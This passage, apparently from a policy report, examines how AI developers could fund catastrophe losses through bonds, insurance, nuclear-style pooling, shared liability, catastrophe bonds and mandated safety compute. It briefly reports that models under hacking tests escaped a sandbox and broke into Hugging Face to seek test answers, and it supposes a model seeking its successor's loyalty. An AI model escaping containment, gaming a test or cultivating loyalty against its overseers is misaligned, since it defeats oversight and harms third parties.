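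Cornwell and Costanza tested the idea with a computer game in which each player ran a firm for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. The game first charged players for damage after it occurred, in amounts that were partly random. Between years 20 and 40, it switched to a bond. Players made more profit per unit of waste under the bond, but they always played under the bond second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

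The full scheme cannot work for frontier AI, because nobody could post enough money to cover the worst case. A regulator would have to accept a smaller sum, and the scheme would then lose its main guarantee, that the money always matches the possible harm.

### What happened with coal mines

American coal mining has long used smaller bonds. Since 1977, federal law has required mine operators to restore the land they dig up and to provide financial assurance that the work will get done. Regulators held about $10.2 billion in such assurance in 2017, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office. About 76% was in surety bonds, 12% in collateral such as cash and securities, and 12% in "self-bonds", which were the operators' own promises to pay.

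Operators forfeited more than 450 of these assurances between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. In the rest, regulators had not yet determined whether it would be enough. Boyd reviewed American rules of this kind across industries and concluded that they significantly improve cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement, though they could be better designed.

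Some of the shortfalls in GAO's report have close parallels in AI. Regulators are not allowed to permit a mine they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the initial bond leaves out the cost of cleaning it up. When pollution appears anyway, the operator may not have the money to pay more. An AI regulator would probably also refuse to approve a model it expected to cause a catastrophe, so it might set the bond as though none could happen. Asking for more money later is unreliable. Utah never received another $195,000 it wanted from an operator that had already gone bankrupt.

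Sureties can fail as well. Alabama had collected only $127,000 of the $760,000 that one insolvent surety had guaranteed. Surety bonds are also a poor fit for obligations with no clear end. A mine operator can show that new vegetation has survived for five or ten years, but water may need treatment indefinitely, so some regulators allow trust funds for water treatment. A model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) have been published or stolen poses a similarly open-ended problem, because its developer can never show that the danger has passed.

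### The companies that guaranteed themselves

Mining companies favoured self-bonds because these cost them nothing, as Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’* explains. To qualify, an operator needed a history of solvency and had to pass one of several financial tests, such as having a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States.

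Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Together they had $2.2 billion of self-bonds, including $1.14 billion held by Peabody (Insurance Journal's *Arch Coal Agrees to Fund Mine Cleanups to Exit Bankruptcy* (2016)). The campaign group Public Citizen blames the companies' heavy borrowing in 2011 to expand production of coal for steelmaking, when its price was at its peak (*Alpha, Arch, Peabody Energy* (2016)).

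The financial tests missed the problem partly because they were applied to subsidiaries rather than their parent companies. A federal fact sheet from February 2015, quoted in slides from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, acknowledged that Peabody and Arch might not qualify for self-bonding. Their wholly owned subsidiaries did qualify, and had legally given the guarantees. But GAO points out that a parent in trouble can draw on its subsidiary's assets.

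Wyoming had the most at stake. During the bankruptcies, each company promised the state only a fraction of what it had guaranteed. The figures for Alpha are from the GAO, and the others are from the Columbia slides, which give a slightly higher amount for Alpha's promise.

| Company | Self-bonded in Wyoming | Promised to the state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
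| Arch | $486 million | $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody | $790 million | $127 million | 16% |

In 2015, before the bankruptcy, Wyoming ordered Alpha to replace its self-bond. The replacement didn't come for about 17 months, and the state let Alpha keep mining without valid assurance because it reasoned that a working mine was more likely to pay for its own clean-up than a closed one. In West Virginia, Alpha had self-bonded more than $240 million. The Sierra Club (2016), an environmental campaign group, argued that this left regulators little choice but to approve a risky plan to save the company.

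Taxpayers avoided the worst outcome because all three companies survived bankruptcy and, by October 2017, had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. The self-bonds had given the states almost no security, and GAO recommended that Congress abolish them. The federal Bureau of Land Management had already abolished them for metal mining in 2001, noting that a company sound enough to self-bond should have little trouble finding another guarantee.

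### Pledging shares or chips

A developer that offered its own shares as a bond would in effect be self-bonding. At Anthropic's closing value of $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, just over 1% of its shares would have been worth $20 billion. If a disaster cut the price by 90%, the same shares would fetch $2 billion. The pledge would also do little to deter risk-taking, since shareholders would lose that value in a disaster whether or not they had pledged the shares. A regulator could count the shares at a discount, but no one knows the right discount. Anthropic's value was uncertain even without a disaster, as media reports before the listing put its target anywhere from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026)).

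Chips are somewhat better, because other companies can use them. But an AI catastrophe might lead governments to restrict large-scale computing everywhere, and every developer's chips would lose value together, as coal mines did when demand fell. New generations of chips also make old ones cheaper. A developer can pledge only what it owns, and Anthropic gets much of its compute from others. Rijo counts at least $269 billion that Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

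A regulator would also face Wyoming's dilemma. Seizing a developer's chips would shut down services that many businesses depend on, so the regulator might hesitate to do it. Cash or government bonds held by a third party avoid this problem.

### What it costs and how big it must be

Unlike equity, money posted as a bond sits idle. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer could earn 10% a year in its own business and the government bonds it posts pay 4%. A $20 billion bond would then seem to cost it $1.2 billion a year. The true cost is probably lower, because investors should accept a lower return on the part of a company that is held in safe assets, as Admati and Hellwig argue about bank equity. A company that can easily raise more money can post the bond and carry on as before.

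Small companies often can't afford to hold reserves or post a bond. As public construction projects grew, surety requirements priced out potential bidders, and some American states cut the required guarantee from the full contract value to a quarter or a third (ENR's *Surety Guarantees*). Setting the bond as a percentage of revenue would be easier on newcomers, but a small company with a dangerous model would post almost nothing. Basing the bond on what a model can do would spare companies whose models could not cause a catastrophe. A small company at the frontier would still have to find the money or stay out, and by Shavell's reasoning that is sometimes the right result.

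Changing a large developer's conduct takes more money than any of these schemes would raise. In the earlier example, a developer needed $50 billion at stake before it would run a programme that cut the yearly risk by one percentage point. With a $6 billion bond, it would pay at most 1% of that, or $60 million a year, for a programme that costs $500 million a year. Even this overstates the bond's effect, because a developer with $20 billion of assets that lodges $6 billion of them has no more to lose than before, unless the money would otherwise have gone to owners or other creditors.

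A richer developer may already have $50 billion at stake, but only if courts would make it pay. A bond with clear terms could pay out without years of litigation. A regulator might also take part of the bond sooner, when a model breaks out of a test environment, whether or not anyone is hurt, much as Weil would award damages for near misses. If the same programme cut the yearly chance of a near miss from 20% to 10%, a forfeit of $5 billion would be enough to justify the programme. The developer would then have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the regulator would need its own inspectors, like those who visit coal mines every month.

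## Could insurance, a shared pool or investors cover the loss?

Reserves and posted bonds use the developer's own money. Insurers, rival developers or investors could add theirs, so victims of a large disaster might receive more than the developer owns. But a developer that passes the loss to others has less reason to prevent it.

### How insurance changes the care a company takes

An insurer wants fewer accidents because it pays for them. It can charge risky customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover anyone who ignores its safety rules, and make each customer pay the first part of any loss. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that American car insurers also funded crash-test ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. He credits insurers' safety engineers with part of the fall in workplace injury rates, which halved between 1926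 and 1945, after employers had become liable for injuries.

Insurance also brings moral hazard, and how much depends on whether the premium reflects what the company does. Take the invented developer from earlier, with $20 billion of assets, a 2% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $0.5 billion safety programme that would halve that chance. If insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out on average, the programme saves the developer these amounts:

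| Insurance | Yearly saving from the programme |
|---|---|
| None | 1% of its own $20 billion = $0.2 billion |
| $100 billion of cover, premium based on actual risk | Premium falls from $2 billion to $1 billion = $1 billion |
| $100 billion of cover, premium based on revenue | Nothing |
| $2 billion of cover, premium based on actual risk | 1% of $22 billion = $0.22 billion |

Only full cover at a risk-based premium makes the programme worth its cost for the developer. Full cover at a premium based on revenue is worse than no insurance, because the developer would turn down even a $0.1 billion programme with the same effect. However, no insurer sells $100 billion of cover. A more realistic $2 billion policy hardly changes the developer's incentive, because a $100 billion disaster would still take everything it owns, so it would have to improve safety mainly through inspections and conditions.

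A law that makes developers buy insurance moves the capital requirement to the insurer. If an insurer sells a $2 billion policy for $200 million a year and a disaster triggers the full payout in the first year, it has to find the other $1.8 billion. Regulators therefore require insurers to hold more capital when they take on more risk. This is safer for victims than relying on the developer's own share price. But someone still has to judge how risky an AI policy is before setting the capital required for it, and an insurer that understates the risk can hold less capital.

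### What insurers cover now

Many companies' liability policies date from before generative AI and don't mention it, so an insurer may have to pay for an AI accident it didn't account for in its premiums. In response, insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. More than 60 filed exclusions for upcoming policies in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By April, state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint.

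An insurer can file an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but has said it has no current plans to apply it. Still, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) explained that in September most insurers' policies still left open whether AI was covered. Such wording invites disputes over claims. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty".

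These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. Frontier developers, by contrast, cannot buy enough cover. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report from October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Insurers fear that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once, whereas insurance normally relies on most customers having no accident in a given year.

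An incident in July 2026 showed how uncertain insurance cover can be. Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from a sealed environment to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for the answers to the test. No customer data was touched. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to rely on. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of compute for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed by the time CSIS published its report. Some policies cover acts by a "user" of a computer system. If that means only an employee or contractor, they may not cover a model acting on its own.

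Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance-law scholars, think the alarm about exclusions is exaggerated. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Such a market may well develop for lawsuits over chatbots' mistakes, but it is less likely to develop for catastrophes, since ordinary policies already exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, whether or not AI is involved.

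The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance. Several recent state measures take other approaches. Illinois and New York require frontier developers to obtain outside audits. A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August, would create a presumption that a developer is not liable for a type of harm if a licensed body has verified its system against that risk. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have made some developers liable for harm from their models. The law he signed the next year requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, but it doesn't focus on liability, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

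That omission matters for insurance too. In comments on a report for California policymakers, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance probably won't work without liability. If courts won't hold a developer responsible, it has little to insure, and its insurer has little reason to make it safer.

### A compulsory policy for catastrophes

Trout compares two laws that would make developers buy insurance. He rejects the first and recommends the second.

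| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers, and businesses that deploy AI | The few developers at the very frontier |
| What it covers | Many harms, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can write in many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
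| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a pure captive | Only insurers with a high financial-strength rating, and no pure captives |

A pure captive is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A developer that used one to meet the requirement would keep the loss within its own group, much as the coal companies did with their self-bonds, and no independent insurer would inspect the developer.

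Trout expects the broad law to achieve little. Insurance already covers most small accidents, and customers punish companies for them anyway. Insurers competing for a new market would keep premiums low and wait to see what claims came in. They would also exclude catastrophes if they could, though developers have the weakest incentives to prevent those.

Too few insurers would be willing to provide cover under the narrow law. From conversations with the industry, Trout expects a few to offer catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of that sum. He doubts they would cover much more than $500 million. So he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If developers refused, the government could make insurance companies cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association, which would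 charge more.

A mutual has some advantages. It returns surplus premiums to its members, and developers could lend it engineers who understand the models. If it were the only insurer, it could pay for safety research without the risk that a competitor would use the results to undercut it.

The mutual's capital would come from its members, though, so developers would again be relying largely on one another's money. The members would also decide how strict to be. In the earlier example, a programme costing $500 million a year reduces the expected payout on a $2 billion policy by only $20 million, so developers that looked only at their premiums would not vote for it. All the members might share an interest in lax rules even if, as Trout replies to such concerns, no single member would control the board. An insurer owned by other companies could insist on the programme more easily because it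 wouldn't bear the cost, which is an argument for the joint underwriting association, Trout's second choice.

Trout also responds to objections to regulating through insurance. One is that insurers would lobby to limit developers' liability. He replies that plaintiffs' lawyers push against such limits, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. Another is that private inspectors might discourage governments from building their own expertise. Trout takes this seriously and leaves a full answer to later work, but notes that governments have sometimes adopted rules that insurers tried first.

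The most serious objection is that nobody can price the risk. Trout's best evidence against this objection comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Accident records later showed that the insurers were closer. Insurers often charge extra when they are unsure, so caution may partly explain why they were closer. Caution is useful in setting a premium, but the insurers also knew what kind of accident they were pricing. By contrast, before September 11, 2001, insurers included terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion.

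### The record of cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked, and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that the market grew but security did not improve as officials had hoped.

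Cyber insurers lacked good data because companies left many attacks unreported, and last year's attacks were a poor guide to this year's. Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires rather than testing customers' systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) while leaving some old accounts without it. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid the same as before. This is the revenue-based premium in the earlier table, although cyber policies cover only part of the loss.

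Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same outcome for AI insurance, since AI systems change faster and are at least as hard to inspect. They also expect insurers to exclude or limit the worst risks, as cyber insurers did with state-sponsored attacks. They think only rules that apply before harm occurs, such as compulsory audits and incident reports, will make much difference.

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic protections to require. An AI insurer could likewise test a model by attacking it before covering it, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. He also points to cyber insurers' profits. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers $3 billion, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums.

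Schwarcz and Wolff agree that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent but doubt that it makes customers safer, so those profits do not settle the argument. They and Trout also disagree about the industry's worst period. Trout blames the sharp rise in claims in 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic can't explain all of it.

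Trout adds that even a crude premium discourages reckless expansion, because it rises as a company grows. This effect would be slight for a frontier developer. If the premium were 10% of the sum insured, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Trout's stronger reply is that an insurer covering a few developers for billions of dollars each has far more reason to study them than a cyber insurer with thousands of small customers. Schwarcz himself accepted, in earlier work with Abraham, that specialised insurers can reduce losses.

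Both sides worry about insurers that protect their customers from lawsuits instead of preventing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. Trout proposes making developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, so that they would gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness. Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might prefer low industry standards, because courts often judge a company by what its rivals do.

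### How American nuclear power shares the cost

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created the arrangement that Trout and others most want to adapt. Utilities had been unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so Congress required insurance and capped liability. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, as many now exclude AI, but a dedicated scheme covers nuclear accidents.

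The sums below were current in 2025 and come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
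| Surcharge | The same owners, if the first two layers are not enough | Another 5%, or about $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The owners therefore face a combined limit of about $16.3 billion. Site insurance costs an average of $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the cover. The rates Trout expects for AI catastrophes are at least 20 times as high. Insurers also adjust each plant's premium after inspections by their own engineers.

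Reactor owners pay most of the money only after an accident, through retrospective premiums that the law limits to $24.7 million per reactor a year. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years, which spares owners a sudden bill but means victims might have to wait. This second layer is untested because no accident has yet cost more than the first layer covers. Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. Their staff gave evacuated families money for living expenses while the emergency was still going on.

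A worse accident could exhaust the whole scheme. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because owners don't insure against the worst accidents they might cause. Supporters reply that victims can count on being paid without first winning a long court case. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences.

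Each owner also has a reason to monitor the others, because it helps pay for their accidents. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the institute got a utility's two top executives dismissed by showing ignored warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. Concern for their reputations and the threat of tougher regulation probably motivated the owners too, so shared premiums explain only part of this oversight.

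Trout's 2024 paper proposes similar rules for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, again without proof of negligence. Making one party responsible avoids lawsuits between developers and the businesses using their models, and lets insurers concentrate their money on a few policies. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance. Trout thinks compulsory insurance would also correct a bias in the AI race, where the developer that most underestimates the danger is most likely to get ahead.

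Trout suggests that a limit much above, say, $200 billion would add little to developers' caution. That is ten times the most he later estimated a company could insure commercially. For disasters that insurers can't cover, he proposes that the government act as insurer and charge developers premiums based on their risk, which it could spend on safety. The premiums would act as a tax on risk, even for a disaster so severe that nobody could pay claims afterwards.

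The nuclear scheme is an imperfect fit for AI. Reactors are in known places, one federal agency licenses them, and an accident happens at a single site. CSIS points out that a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with different regulators, so a law would have to define carefully which events count. In a July 2026 report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, large insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest about $500 million of private insurance, an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and government support above that. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each might have to pay $4 billion, about 25 times the nuclear charge per reactor.

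### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The developers would not have to set up an insurer first. He calls this shared residual liability. It resembles the state guaranty associations that make surviving insurers cover a failed insurer's obligations.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example causes $100 billion of harm and pays all $20 billion it has. Four rivals would owe the remaining $80 billion. If a formula gave them shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would owe $32 billion, $24 billion, $16 billion and $8 billion. The $0.5 billion safety programme would halve the chance of disaster and save the rivals a combined $0.8 billion a year on average, so they would gain even if they paid for the whole programme.

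The main attraction of shared liability is that a developer that discovers a good way to control its models would want its rivals to use it too. At present it has reason to keep the method to itself, or not to look for one at all. Friedman expects that under shared liability developers would agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits and perhaps form a mutual. Competition law might block such agreements, so he suggests the statute could exempt them.

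Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests setting the shares by formula, much as the FDIC does for banks' payments, with inputs such as compute, revenue from AI and the number of parameters (adjustable numbers learned in training) in the developer's models. These inputs mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its safety spending without changing its models or sales would owe the same share. The formula would need some measure of safety to reward that spending.

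One objection is moral hazard, since rivals would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has paid all it can. The developer therefore has as much to lose as it would without the scheme. He adds that the scheme would move losses beyond that point from the public to companies that understand the technology and can object to reckless behaviour.

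Friedman is less sure that a developer should always have to fail before its rivals pay. A failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less responsible company might buy its assets and hire its staff. He considers other triggers, such as damages reaching a fixed sum or a percentage of what the developer can pay, or a regulator's decision. Any of these would bring back moral hazard. To limit it, he suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans to the developer that caused the harm and denying that developer government grants.

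The scheme would raise more money than any insurance policy on offer, but it has two weaknesses. Rivals can put pressure on a developer only if they know what it is doing, and developers guard their methods closely. Rivals might also be short of money just when they had to pay. An AI disaster large enough to bankrupt one developer would probably drive down every developer's share price and frighten their lenders. The payments could then bankrupt a second developer, and the rest would have to cover what it owed. The nuclear scheme avoids this by limiting what each reactor owner pays, but that leaves some damage uncovered.

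### Selling the risk to investors

Investors outside the industry could provide money before a disaster by buying catastrophe bonds. Buyers lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Insurers have long used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and Reti and Weil propose them for AI.

The developer would set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to sell bonds to investors and hold their money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a return, called a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If no disaster occurred before the bond ended, the investors would get their money back. If a disaster did occur, the vehicle would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Since the vehicle would already hold the money, victims would not depend on the developer or an insurer staying solvent.

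Everything then turns on what counts as a disaster. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger:

- **A court award.** This ties the payment to proven harm, but victims and investors might wait years for the result.
- **A measurable event**, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. Payment could be quick, but the event might not be a good sign of catastrophe.
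- **Total losses from AI across the industry.** Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but each developer would have less to gain from being safer than the others.

The Hugging Face break-in shows the problem with using a measurable event as the trigger. If the trigger had been a model escaping its test environment, the money might have been released although little harm followed. But excluding such escapes might also mean missing the start of something worse. Reti and Weil suggest combining two of the approaches. A technical failure would move the money into a protected account, and a court would later decide whether to pay it out.

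To encourage safety, the proposal would tie the coupon each developer pays to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. The index would work like a credit rating, with safer developers paying less. It could draw on work by existing evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, and developers would have to publish risk data and accept audits.

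Investors would want a high return because nobody knows how likely a payout is. Reti and Weil assume that the bonds would lose 2% of their value in an average year. Buyers of existing catastrophe bonds have typically wanted an extra return of two to five times the expected loss. For something as unfamiliar as AI, Reti and Weil assume four to six times:

$$\text{yearly payment} = 2\% + (4 \text{ to } 6) \times 2\% = 10\% \text{ to } 14\% \text{ of the cover}$$

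They then suppose that five large developers each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million together:

$$\frac{\$50\text{ million}}{0.14} \approx \$357\text{ million} \qquad\qquad \frac{\$50\text{ million}}{0.10} = \$500\text{ million}$$

That comes to about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil call this a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Both figures are small next to the disasters Friedman uses for comparison.

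| Source of money | Amount | Share of Hurricane Katrina's $125 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported insurance | Up to $0.3 billion | 0.2% |
| First AI catastrophe bonds | $0.35–0.5 billion | 0.3–0.4% |
| One policy at the minimum under Trout's narrow mandate | $2 billion | 1.6% |
| Larger bond market that Reti and Weil think possible | $3–5 billion | 2.4–4% |
| Price-Anderson scheme, one accident | $16.3 billion | 13% |

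The first bonds would cover at most 2.5% of the $20 billion liability that Trout used as a test, and almost none of the cost of a $16 trillion pandemic. At the same prices, covering $20 billion would cost developers $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year. Together they could probably afford that, but investors might not want to take on so much of the risk. Investors buy hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so investors would lose money on the bonds just as their shares fell. Reti and Weil suggest that some investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks.

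They also argue that a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, since it might mean the danger is greater than developers and regulators assume. But it might equally mean that investors dislike the trigger or cannot judge the risk at all.

The bonds would help victims more than they would improve safety. Each developer would pay a coupon of $10 million a year, so even a perfect rating that cut the coupon to nothing would save only one-fiftieth of the cost of the safety programme in the example. If the bonds covered $20 billion, split equally among five developers, a rating that cut the coupon from 14% to 10% would save each developer $160 million a year, enough to fund some serious safety work but not the whole programme.

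## Could a required share of spending or compute on safety replace capital?

A regulator could also order a developer to work on safety, instead of trying to make its owners fear losses. It would set a safety share, the fraction of the developer's budget or compute that must go to safety work. Capital stays on the balance sheet until a loss uses it up, but the developer spends the safety share each year to make a disaster less likely, so none of it is left for the victims if a disaster happens anyway. A third of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, for example, would have been $6.4 billion. That would have paid for researchers and chips, but people harmed by a model in 2026 could not have claimed any of it.

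The developer in the earlier example skipped its $0.5 billion safety programme because others would have borne most of the damage. A required safety share would make it spend the money however little it stood to lose, but wouldn't ensure that the money was spent well. Owners have a financial reason to look for the work that lowers the risk most only if they have enough at stake, and a quota doesn't give them that stake. In the example, spending $0.5 billion is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by at least half a percentage point, and a developer could meet the quota without reducing that chance at all.

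A percentage does have an advantage over a fixed amount, because a 25% share of compute grows as the developer buys more chips, and a small company would have to set aside only a little.

### From a third of the budget to a fifth of the compute

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The money would go to work such as making models honest, understanding how they reach their answers, testing them for dangerous abilities and reducing bias. They considered a third comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable. The figure is a judgement about priorities, not a calculation of how much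 research the problems need. They also didn't expect the spending to be enough by itself, since they asked for legal liability, outside audits and government powers to halt development.

In July 2023, OpenAI made a narrower promise, pledging 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats the pledge as a forerunner of the current proposals. OpenAI announced the pledge along with a new team, which it later disbanded, and critics had understood the compute to be for that team. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping its promise. Outsiders could not settle the matter without figures on how OpenAI used its compute.

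The words "to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. If, for example, a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of what it had at the start is only 1.25% of what it has four years later. A binding rule would have to apply to current compute and specify whether that means all of it or only the part used for research.

The share depends heavily on which compute is counted. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The share of all its compute, including what serves customers, must be lower. Gan adds that the estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic runs and plans its compute as a single pool, so it doesn't yet keep the accounts an auditor would need.

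No government yet requires AI developers to devote a minimum share of spending or compute to safety. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended). They also accepted independent audits and oversight by a board committee. As Gan points out, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

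### Publication in place of a definition

Most of the 2026 proposals come from people who want to slow AI development as well as make it safer. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research (research that AI systems do themselves). IFP, a think tank, replied in August with a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and a company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing new applications or safety work.

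The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published more drastic options the same month in *How to pace the US frontier*. One would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group would impose such limits by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

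These minimums would restrain growth much as a capital requirement does. Under the AI Futures Project's figures, a developer that wanted one more unit of compute for capability research would need 14 more for customers and 5 more for safety. The developer would have to find customers for the extra capacity as well as raise money.

Normally, somebody would have to judge whether each experiment was really about safety. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find this very hard, because the company knows far more about the work and most research advances both safety and capabilities. Publishing the research is meant to make this judgement unnecessary. If a company used its safety compute to make models more capable, it would pay the whole cost and then give the results to its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

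Publication has a price, however. The most useful safety experiments often involve a company's own latest models and code, and a company that had to reveal these might test something less relevant instead. The AI Futures Project would therefore phase the rule in:

1. Start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.
2. Require companies to publish all results and code by default, except for approved secrets such as the design of a model.
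3. Let researchers ask outside auditors to keep more of their work private, while the auditors make sure that any advance in capabilities still comes out.
4. Adjust the exceptions until the compute seems to produce safety research without too much progress in capabilities, then raise the minimum to something like 25%.

Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety organisations. For the customer share, they would have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from other firms. Otherwise a company could count work for its next model as service to customers.

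The AI Futures Project acknowledges that, by its modelling, most of the extra time from fixed shares would come while AI models were still fairly weak, when it's worth least. Fixed shares also don't change in response to warnings. If a developer caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people, the developer should withdraw the model until it had a remedy, but it could leave the model running and still meet both minimums. Unless a regulator ties the shares to a trigger, they do nothing like prompt corrective action in banking.

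### A trigger borrowed from nuclear power

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes one. The pseudonymous author, writing on the forum LessWrong, wants companies to commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The share would go on rising after that. GPT-6 Astra, which the author names as the strongest public model at the time of the attack discussed below, scores 169.

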